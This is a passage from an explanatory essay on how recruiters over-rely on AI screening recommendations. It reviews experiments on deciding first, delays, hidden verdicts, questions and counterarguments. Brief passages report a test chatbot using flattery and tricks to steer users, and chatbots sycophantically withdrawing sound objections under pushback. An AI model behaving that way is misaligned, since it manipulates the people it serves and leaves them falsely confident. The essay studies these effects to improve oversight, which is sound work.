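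Zipperling and colleagues examined what happens when the AI's treatment of men and women differs from the reviewer's own. In one experiment, participants decided whether to give credit to ten applicants, and in the other they judged whether offenders would commit another crime within two years. They made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The AI had a gender bias for only some participants. Some participants also saw an explanation of which characteristics most influenced the AI's recommendations in general.

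The researchers measured bias as the difference between the acceptance rates for men and women, and compared each participant's bias with the AI's. The closer the two were, the fairer participants considered the AI and the fewer of its recommendations they overrode. The explanations had no significant effect on how fair the AI seemed.

Arithmetic may explain part of the link with overrides. A participant who initially approves many more men than women must disagree with some recommendations from an AI that approves both equally, and so has more occasions to override it. The link with perceived fairness is harder to explain this way. It also matches a study by Wang and colleagues (2023), cited by Zipperling and colleagues, in which students preferred a biased career recommendation system to one that the researchers had debiased.

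Correcting the software may therefore achieve less than an employer expects. If it stops marking applicants down for career gaps, recruiters who distrust such gaps will disagree with it more often and may reject the same people by overriding it. Zipperling and colleagues found that equal recommendations could turn into unequal decisions in this way. The employer also can't rely on recruiters' opinions of whether the software is fair, because those who share its bias are the least likely to complain.

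## Making reviewers decide first, wait or ask for the recommendation

A recruiter can skip an explanation as easily as a CV. Cognitive forcing functions make skipping harder by requiring a step before the recruiter can accept a recommendation. In their cost-benefit account, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a change in costs, since forcing makes people spend mental effort they might otherwise have saved. Once a recruiter has read Dana's file to make a first decision, accepting the red label unchecked saves very little work.

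### What the recruiter sees

If the employer wants recruiters to decide first, the dashboard shows Dana's answers and CV without a label. The recruiter reads them and clicks "interview" or "reject". The red label and the score of 0.43 then appear, and the recruiter can keep or change the decision. Until that point, the employer also has to hide anything else that reveals the score. If the dashboard lists applicants from the highest score to the lowest, a recruiter who finds Dana near the bottom already knows roughly what the software recommends.

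With a delay, the recruiter opens the file and sees a message that the AI is still processing it. The recommendation appears after, say, 30 seconds. The delay is meant to get the recruiter to look through the file and form a view before comparing it with the recommendation, but the recruiter may look at a phone instead. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the 2,404 applications to an average position in the pymetrics data would also take 20 hours. And the message would be untrue, because the software would have scored Dana long before anyone opened her file.

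With advice on request, the recruiter sees the label only after clicking a button. A recruiter who feels sure about Dana may never click it, while one in a hurry can click at once and carry on as before. Buçinca and colleagues regard this as a light form of forcing. They also cite evidence that people resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea, a problem the button would avoid.

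The fourth method shows the recommendation immediately but leaves out part of the explanation. For example, Dana's label might come with the words "low continuity of employment" but no dates, so the recruiter would have to find the gap in her CV and work out what it meant.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three steps on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. They chose both from lists of about ten.

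Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw which ingredients a simulated AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with figures for carbohydrate saved and similarity in flavour. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The remaining participants saw the same advice and explanation, but only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

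Each participant answered 13 questions with each of two designs. The first question in each set was for practice, and the AI identified the right ingredient in nine of the other 12 (75%). When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that had little, so anyone who compared the photograph with the AI's list could have found the mistake.

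| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Making people decide first, wait or ask for the recommendation more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but they still found it far less often than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, these methods and plain explanations gave nearly the same result, and both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

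The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. But judging by the number of decisions analysed, only about 44 people used each design, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The experiment gives no good reason to prefer a delay to a button, or either to deciding first.

The result for deciding first is more discouraging than it looks. Before seeing the advice, people in that group were in the same position as those without AI, who found the right ingredient 49% of the time on these questions. If their final accuracy was near the 27% average for forcing, they must have given up almost half of their right answers after the AI contradicted them.

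Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited, because these participants had picked ingredients that were not on the plate for more than 55% of the questions. This is a normal precaution in online research, but it means the results provide little evidence about people who are barely paying attention. Recruiters like that may be the very ones an employer wants forcing for.

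### How often the software has to be wrong

If forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The size of the harm follows from the table. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so

share right overall = 0.25 × (share right when the AI is wrong) + 0.75 × (share right when the AI is right).

With plain explanations, the last share comes to (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%. With forcing, it comes to (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%. Forcing thus gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, forcing improves decisions only when

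19*e* > 5(1 − *e*),

which means that *e* has to exceed 5/24, or about 21%.

This is a rough inference from rounded averages. Rounding alone could put the threshold anywhere between about 16% and 25%, and sampling error widens that range. The existence of a loss is better supported than its size, because Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice in this experiment. The threshold also depends on what counts as success. If people had to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, the same calculation gives about 44%.

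Suppose a recruiter responded to forcing as these participants did, and the software made 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations. Forcing on every application would prevent 1.9 wrong decisions and cause 4.5. An employer could do better by forcing only where the software's confidence is low. In the earlier example of confidence scores, 20 of the 100 recommendations had a confidence of 62% and contained 7.6 of the mistakes. Forcing on those 20 alone would prevent 1.4 wrong decisions and cause 0.6. The net gain would be less than one correct decision per hundred applications, but the recruiter would avoid most of the extra work of forcing on every application. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend reserving forcing for the small fraction of cases in which it is likely to improve the decision.

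In screening, one kind of mistake is worse than the other, although the analysis so far treats them as equally bad. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a red label gives the employer an unnecessary interview, while one who wrongly accepts it deprives Dana of her chance at the job. If the employer considers the second mistake three times as serious as the first, forcing on red labels becomes worthwhile once more than about 8% of them are wrong. Much ordinary screening software could easily be that inaccurate. The case for forcing therefore depends mainly on how much an employer minds rejecting good candidates.

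### Who gains from forcing and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and divided their participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The groups differed more clearly when people also had to choose the best replacement. The share who succeeded rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the low scorers' increase could be due to chance.

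The researchers analysed the two halves separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not prove that the gains differ. But repeating the break-even calculation for each half also suggests a difference, with a threshold of about 17% for people who like effortful thinking and 29% for the rest. These figures are even rougher than the 21% for everyone.

With plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those who enjoy it less, who made more mistakes of their own. Making people decide first, wait or ask for the recommendation reduced those figures to 57% and 37%. Employers could therefore be wrong to assume that their most thoughtful recruiters need no help.

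The Communications of the ACM news article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing steps, but their ratings were more mixed. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with plain explanations. That difference was not significant, and both scores were well above the 3.13 for working without AI. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

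Two other results suggest that some people disliked the forcing designs. People with a high need for cognition liked and trusted these designs significantly less than the plain ones, while people with a low need for cognition showed no such difference. The people who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to rate the system lower on trust and preference. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between designs that people accept and designs that work. But catching the AI's errors could also have caused the lower ratings, since someone who has just noticed it overlook the rice on a plate has good reason to trust it less.

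Complaints still matter to an employer, because recruiters will look for ways around a step that annoys them. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the same article, expects doctors and lawyers to put up with more friction than people making routine decisions, who usually abandon software that demands effort. Recruiters are professionals, but screening is among their most routine tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people with a low need for cognition, who did not seem to mind them. But it would be hard for an employer to defend giving each recruiter a personality test to set how strict their steps are.

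### Keeping or changing a first answer

Deciding first is the best studied of the forcing steps. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested it with simulated criminal cases, in experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first, then confirm or modify it, so they never record an opinion of their own. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend.

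In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases with seven witness statements each, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating before giving their own judgement, and half gave their judgement first.

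In two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. Part of the advantage of judging first was inevitable, because advice people haven't seen can't affect their judgement. The experiments do show that seeing the advice first distorts reviewers' own opinions. An employer also needs to know whether recruiters stick to a sound opinion once they see the red label.

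Earlier studies that Agudo and colleagues describe give different impressions of how well deciding first works. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases, and may have been sensibly cautious or just reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to.

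Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied the same question with professionals in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from an AI, either seeing its findings from the start or recording their own provisional findings first. Those who recorded their own first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task, which answers one common objection to deciding first, at least for people who were going to examine the image anyway. A recruiter who would otherwise have skipped Dana's file would take longer.

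In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) measured how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. For every question, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw it again with one of six kinds of support.

Participants switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. They switched to the right answer in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. So they gave way to wrong advice at a slightly higher rate than to right advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative self-reliance was 54% (the share of the 203 cases in which participants kept their right answer) and relative AI reliance was 42%. Participants' accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI was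 right about 78% of the time.

Everyone in this experiment answered alone first, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without that step. The results do show the limits of deciding first. A recruiter who has chosen to interview Dana and then sees a red label knows that either the choice or the label is wrong. The label does not help the recruiter find out which, and people in this experiment and in Schemmer's were poor at guessing.

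The six kinds of support might have helped with that: a written explanation, a visual one, the AI's confidence, a chart comparing the AI's record with the participant's, questions about the AI's suggestion, and a step requiring participants to state their own confidence and estimate the AI's. Chen and colleagues call the last four cognitive forcing functions. This stretches the term, since Buçinca and colleagues counted confidence scores as a plain explanation.

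The AI's confidence is the only kind of support whose benefit is reported consistently throughout the paper. According to the abstract, written explanations and the performance chart also improved accuracy significantly. In the detailed results, the improvement comes from visual explanations instead, and the chart's effect is borderline. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the questions made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Only 18 people used each kind of support, so all of these comparisons are weak evidence. Still, they fit poorly with the case for forcing, because the most consistent benefit came from a number people could simply read, and having to state their own confidence produced no detectable gain in accuracy. One participant explained, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase".

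### Partial explanations and compulsory replies

Leaving out part of an explanation takes less of a reviewer's time than deciding first. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants in both experiments received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

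People with a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but full explanations worked better still. On these tasks, the missing information would have helped people more than any extra thinking its absence prompted. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an explanation helped when it made a mistake easy to see. Anyone can check a route by adding up the lengths along it, and hiding some of the information makes that harder. A partial explanation might still be better when the full version is persuasive but hard to check, such as a language model's fluent account of why Dana is unsuitable, but the experiments did not test that.

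The benefit also depended on the difficulty of the task. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) summarises the results as showing that people responded to forcing when they felt able to work out the answer alone, and otherwise relied on the AI. With forcing, a recruiter with no technical background may read Dana's employment history carefully but still defer to the software on her answer about statistics, because forcing can't supply the knowledge needed to judge it.

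Another common idea is to require a written reply. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this with 150 people, who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used flattery or other tricks to steer their choices. For some participants, a second program gave a warning and a question to think about whenever it detected a trick. Some of these participants could dismiss the warning, while others had to type a reply before continuing.

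| | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss did significantly better than no warning. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, and each group had just 30 people, so the experiment does not prove that the written reply did harm. But the written reply did not produce the benefit the researchers had predicted, possibly because the program accepted any text. An employer that requires a reason for each rejection may likewise get a stock phrase, such as "not a good fit", for many of them.

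*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can even increase automation bias. It also mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts.

Fatigue of that kind would be hard to detect in most of these experiments because they lasted a single session. De Jong warns that people who meet the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Buçinca's participants made a dozen scored decisions with each design, while a recruiter might make several hundred in a week. By the end of that week, a recruiter asked to decide first could be clicking "reject" on every file to reveal the label, then clicking again to accept it. The employer's log would record two decisions for each applicant, with the final one always matching the software's.

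De Jong also expects commercial pressure to work against forcing, since a vendor whose product makes recruiters stop and think will compete with vendors whose products don't.

### Anchoring on one's own prejudice

Anchoring means judging by adjusting from a starting point, usually too little. Agudo and colleagues think an AI's assessment works as an anchor when reviewers see it first. Deciding first removes that anchor, but the reviewer's own first decision can become another. If a recruiter distrusts career gaps and has just rejected Dana because of hers, a green label may come too late to change the decision, because the recruiter has already thought of reasons for it and now has to defend it.

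Whether this makes the outcome fairer depends on who is biased. Suppose that men and women are equally qualified and that the recruiter sometimes switches to the software's recommendation when the two disagree. If the recruiter switches in a share *s* of these disagreements, whatever the applicant's sex, the final selection rate for each group is

(1 − *s*) × (the recruiter's own rate) + *s* × (the software's rate).

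In this example, a biased party selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and a fair one selects 40% of each. The table shows the women's final selection rate divided by the men's. A recruiter who switches in 30% of disagreements is about as stubborn as the people in Schemmer's experiment, and one who switches in 70% is more deferential.

| | Switches in 30% of disagreements | Switches in 70% |
|---|---|---|
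| Fair recruiter, biased software | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Biased recruiter, fair software | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Both biased in the same way | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If deciding first makes recruiters more stubborn, applicants will be affected less by the software's biases and more by the recruiters' own. Where both share the same bias, it makes no difference. An employer that has paid to make its software fairer could undo some of the improvement by having recruiters decide first.

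In experiments by Zipperling and colleagues, equal recommendations could turn into unequal decisions, so the outcome in the second row can happen. But all the participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, so deciding first may not have been the cause.

Hiding names and photographs during the first decision, as Jobindex does in its search results, would remove some of the cues that trigger prejudice, but Dana's three-year gap would still be visible. Recording the first decisions would at least show the employer how its recruiters decide without the software, which could reveal that the bias is theirs.

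None of these experiments tested a forcing step on biased hiring advice. The gains in the meal experiment may not carry over, because anyone who looked at the photograph could see the ingredient the AI had missed. A biased recommendation about one applicant may look reasonable even after a careful reading.

Deciding first could still help in hiring. The Americans in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed almost no racial preference for high-status jobs when they chose without AI, but copied the AI's preference when they saw its recommendations. If they had first chosen three candidates from the same five CVs without seeing any recommendations, most would have started with a fairly balanced choice, and even a moderate reluctance to change it would have preserved some of that balance. Researchers could test this by adding that step to the experiment.

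## Replacing the verdict with questions, evidence or counterarguments

Making the recruiter decide first, wait or click a button changes when they see Dana's red label, but not the label itself. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares the usual recommendation tool to a friend called Bluster, who always announces an answer and then defends it. In his view, these forcing steps only make Bluster pause before speaking. Miller wants software more like another friend, Prudence, who asks what you plan to do and gives you the evidence for and against it.

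### One file in four versions

The same software could produce four quite different screens for Dana:

| Version | What the recruiter sees beside Dana's answers and CV |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Reject. Score 0.43. Main reasons: short answers, few matching skills, low continuity of employment. |
| Evidence without a verdict | For an interview: five years as an analyst; a sound answer to the statistics question. Against: short answers; few matching skills; no paid work for three years. |
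| Question | Dana's CV shows three years without paid work. Does this affect how well she could do the job? |
| Case against the AI's own recommendation | Reject. Score 0.43. However, Dana spent the three years caring for a parent. If the gap is left out, her score is 0.65, which is above the cut-off. |

In the second and third versions, the software still calculates the score of 0.43 but the dashboard hides it. These versions are still not neutral, because someone has to choose what to list or ask. For example, a question about Dana's short answers would push the recruiter towards rejecting her.

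### Evidence without a verdict

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think harder about an explanation when it comes without a recommendation. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Three questions covered each nutrition fact. Participants answered the first alone, the second with help from a simulated AI, and the third alone to show whether they had learned anything.

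The researchers measured improvement over the first question as a share of the possible improvement, so 0.42 means that people gained roughly 42% of what they could have gained. For comparison, participants answered other questions without the AI and found out only whether they were right.

| What the AI showed | Improvement with the AI's help | Same question, no AI | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, no AI |
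|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Both, after the person had answered | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people choose, but people learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina infer that people had to think about the explanation to use it. In screening, this design could help recruiters keep the kind of unaided skill the Allegheny hotline staff had.

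But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. The verdict was also easy to guess, because someone who reads "avocados are a significant source of fat" and sees avocado in one of the two meals knows which meal the software selected.

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software hides its recommendation and also gives evidence for and against each option the reviewer considers, including options it rates as unlikely. A conventional explanation only justifies the software's own answer.

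Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with an AI that was wrong half the time. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, along with one of three kinds of help:

| | AI's prediction and the evidence for it | That evidence, without the prediction | Evidence on all three prices, no prediction |
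|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |

(For people who never saw the prediction, these figures only measure how their answers compared with it.) Evidence on all three prices also led people to state their confidence more accurately, and they took no longer than the others.

Compared with showing a prediction, evidence on all three prices lowered overreliance by about 21 points and raised underreliance by about 7. If *e* is the share of predictions that are wrong, the change improves decisions only when

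20.6*e* > 6.6(1 − *e*),

which means that *e* has to exceed about 24%. The true threshold may be higher, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong price may have picked the other wrong one. With software that made 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, the evidence would prevent two wrong decisions and cause six. If, as in the forcing example, wrongly rejecting someone like Dana counts three times as much as an unnecessary interview, hiding the verdict on red labels becomes worthwhile once about 10% of them are wrong.

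The middle column suggests that deleting the verdict is not enough. The people in that group saw evidence without knowing which price it supported, and they mostly ignored it and relied on the facts of the house. Dana's list at least has headings that show the recruiter whether each item counts for or against the candidate.

People also followed misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose medium, although the right answer was high.

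### Why two options are harder than three

Le and colleagues calculated the evidence with a formula that shows what would happen in screening. If *x* is a fact about the case and *h* is a possible answer, the weight of the evidence is

log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

A positive weight supports *h* and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that *h* is "Dana is suitable" and that the weights, using natural logarithms, are:

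| Fact about Dana | Weight |
|---|---|
| Five years as an analyst | +0.6 |
| Sound answer on statistics | +0.7 |
| Short answers | −0.2 |
| Few matching skills | −0.5 |
| Three years without paid work | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.3 |

If the software starts from even odds that an applicant is suitable and treats the facts as independent, a total of −0.3 gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^0.3), or 0.43, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. Without the gap, the total is +0.6 and the probability is 0.65.

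A recruiter who sees the weights can therefore recover the hidden verdict by adding them up. Showing evidence on every option doesn't help either, because there are only two options, and the evidence that Dana is unsuitable is the same list with the signs reversed. When the options were three house prices, a fact could count against "low" without settling the choice between "medium" and "high", and people noticed when two prices were about equally well supported.

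The weight of −0.9 also looks more objective than it is. It means career gaps were about 0.4 times as common among the people the software learned to call suitable as among the rest. If managers who disliked gaps chose those people, the number reflects their dislike, but the dashboard presents it to the recruiter as evidence about Dana.

Still, a list of weights lets the recruiter discount a particular fact, which a verdict does not. Le and colleagues suggest that decision makers multiply each weight by how much the fact should matter. A recruiter who considers the gap irrelevant can set its multiplier to zero and see that the rest of the file favours an interview. This only works if the gap appears on the list. If the software has picked it up indirectly, for instance from the age of Dana's most recent software certificate, the recruiter won't know what to remove.

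### Questions and prompts about assumptions

Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested explanations framed as questions. They asked 204 people whether statements about divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and others got the relevant information as a question. Those who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either other group.

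The AI in this experiment was also always right, so its questions never drew attention to a flaw that wasn't there. The task differed from screening too, because a careful reader can find a logical flaw in the statement itself. The question about Dana's gap sends the recruiter to her CV, which explains it, but the recruiter still has to judge whether three years away matters. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps can immediately answer "yes" and feel that the software agrees.

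Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of question. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had put an error into three of the five plans and carried it over into the drafts. After a first look, participants got one of four treatments:

- A prompt about assumptions asked what the AI must have taken for granted in a step of its plan. People could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
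- A what-if prompt asked them to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Some people got both prompts.
- The rest got neither and clicked "Proceed".

People given the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people given the what-if prompt accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant difference in overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but overreliance was not significantly lower with it than with no prompt. The result is better evidence against what-if prompts than for assumptions prompts.

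A further analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to reverse the ranking. Adjusted accuracy is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. People also appear more accurate on the tasks with errors, the opposite of the main results. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had modelled the chance of being wrong, but the paper describes it as modelling the chance of being right. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is a weak basis for choosing a prompt.

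The two prompts differed in how specific they were, as well as in the kind of thinking they called for. A language model wrote the suggested assumptions for each step, so people received specific ideas about what might be wrong, while the what-if prompt used the same template every time. A specific hint may work better than a general request to think.

Participants rated the combination of both prompts the most helpful, yet it did not significantly reduce overreliance. An employer that chose a prompt by asking its recruiters which one they liked could easily pick one that does not reduce overreliance.

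For Dana, a prompt about assumptions might be "The score is based on the assumption that people with recent, continuous employment do better work. Is that true for this job?" This is more useful than asking whether the recruiter has considered everything, because it identifies a premise that could be wrong. But someone has to know that the score depends on that premise. If a language model guesses the premises from the score and the CV, it may produce a plausible one that had no effect on the result.

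### Arguing against the recommendation

A list of evidence lets the recruiter decide how hard to look at each side, whereas a counterargument gives them reasons to doubt the answer they are about to accept. Miller describes a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists that gives some support for using counterarguments. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

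Those trainees did their own searching, however, and a recruiter who reads the software's objection may not search at all. Suppose that a recruiter would otherwise accept every recommendation. The counterargument persuades the recruiter to overrule a share *w* of the wrong recommendations and a share *r* of the right ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, decisions improve only when

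*w*/*r* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If 20% of recommendations are wrong, the counterargument has to change reviewers' minds four times as often when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right, just to correct as many errors as it introduces. If 10% are wrong, the ratio rises to nine to one. Even if wrong rejections count three times as much, the ratio at 10% is three to one.

If software attaches an objection to every red label, the recruiter has to judge each objection on its content, because its appearance isn't a warning in itself, as it would be from a colleague who objects only when something looks wrong. An employer could instead show an objection only where leaving out a single questionable fact would change the result, as it would for Dana.

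In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more appropriately when a language model argued against those recommendations. A recruiter usually reviews Dana's file alone, without a group to discuss an objection and notice that it is weak.

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose building such disagreement into AI tools generally. Under their "scaffolded cognitive friction", several AI models would show their conflicting reasoning and leave the person to settle the dispute. They expect the surprise of seeing machines disagree to interrupt heuristic reasoning. They support the proposal with psychological theory and a computer classification of 1,223 research papers, but report no experiment on reviewers. They suggest testing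 it by tracking people's pupils and brain activity as well as their eye movements, partly because someone whose gaze jumps between two arguments could be thinking hard or just confused.

Their warning about similar models is useful whether or not the proposal succeeds. Models with similar training tend to agree, so a debate between them may contain little real disagreement. If the second model has also learned to treat career gaps as a bad sign, it may defend Dana by citing her statistics answer without mentioning the assumption that lowered her score.

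### Fluent reasons, hedges and citations

Language models make counterarguments easy to produce, but also less likely to succeed mainly against wrong recommendations. A model can argue as persuasively for an applicant who can't do the job as it can for Dana. A human advocate with a weak case often reveals it by struggling to find anything to say, but a language model rarely struggles. As a result, *w* and *r* in the formula move closer together. The recruiter should give weight to what they can check, such as the dates on the CV and the score without the gap, and very little to how well the counterargument is written.

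Many chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning that they tend to give in to the user's opinion. If the recruiter replies that three years is a long time to be away, the chatbot may call this a reasonable concern and withdraw its objection, although the recruiter has offered no new fact. The recruiter then becomes more confident, having apparently won an argument. An employer could prevent this by showing the objection as fixed text that the recruiter can't reply to. The employer could also test the chatbot beforehand by disputing its sound objections without giving reasons and counting how many it withdraws.

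Language models can also express doubt in words, which should in principle make reviewers more careful. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier work in which opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance. In their own experiment, 208 people used an AI to check eight factual claims. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, for example that two passages contradicted each other. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

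Warren and colleagues expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful and to reduce overreliance, but their summary of the main findings reports no such benefit. People called the documents the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People tended to rely on the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

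The documents may have drawn some of this interest because they were easy to open. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which answers came with links to outside sources, and people clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. Participants relied less on wrong answers when there were links, but since most never opened one, the links may have worked mainly by looking credible.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) concludes that a citation meant to help physicians check an AI's answer can instead take the place of checking. This is risky when the sources don't support the answer. A recruiter who sees "low continuity (CV, page 2)" may assume that page 2 justifies the low score, even though that page explains the employment gap.

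Hedges can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a summary of Dana's application reads, "Her employment history may raise some questions about long-term commitment, although other explanations are possible." The sentence sounds careful, but it raises a suspicion that nothing in the file supports. If the model hedges like this about everyone, the recruiter also can't use the hedge to decide which files to read closely. An explanation that identified the conflict between the score and the CV would give the recruiter something to check: "The score counts the gap as a sign of low commitment, but according to the CV she was caring for a parent."

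### Recruiters in a hurry

All these designs require more thought than a red label does, and recruiters have little time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. A hurried recruiter could count two points for Dana and three against, and reject her. The list would then have become a verdict again, and a worse one than the score, because counting weights every point equally.

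*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergencies and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a simulated AI organised the patient's information, in others it also made a recommendation, and in the rest there was no AI. Clinicians made significantly more correct decisions with both the information and the recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Information alone produced no significant improvement.

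The two kinds of help did not differ significantly, and with only 35 clinicians the experiment could have missed a benefit from information alone. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made up their minds, so some used it to check their own decision. The experiment doesn't support removing the recommendation altogether, but it also doesn't show that experts in a hurry need one from the start.

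Mastrianni and colleagues also describe three experiments on time pressure with non-experts. In one, by Rastogi and others, people saw an AI's prediction first and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, by Cao and others, people decided first and were more willing to accept the AI's advice when they had more time. People in a hurry seem to stick with whatever came first. In the third, by Swaroop and others, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when recommendations were shown at the start. A hurried recruiter might be swayed by whichever side of Dana's list comes first, so the employer should at least vary the order.

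A question works only if the reviewer is willing to look for the answer, and questions are even easier to skip than evidence. Requiring an answer doesn't solve this, since the typed replies in *AI Watchdog* did no better than a warning people could dismiss.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the decision maker has time to explore, and accepts that ordinary recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. Screening has high stakes for Dana, but the recruiter does it at scale. Weighing the evidence on every application below the cut-off for an average pymetrics position would take 50 hours at three minutes each. An employer could show the evidence only for rejections that depend on one disputable fact. Dana's would be among them if the software can identify the gap as the reason for her low score.

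## Showing reviewers bias that a single case does not reveal

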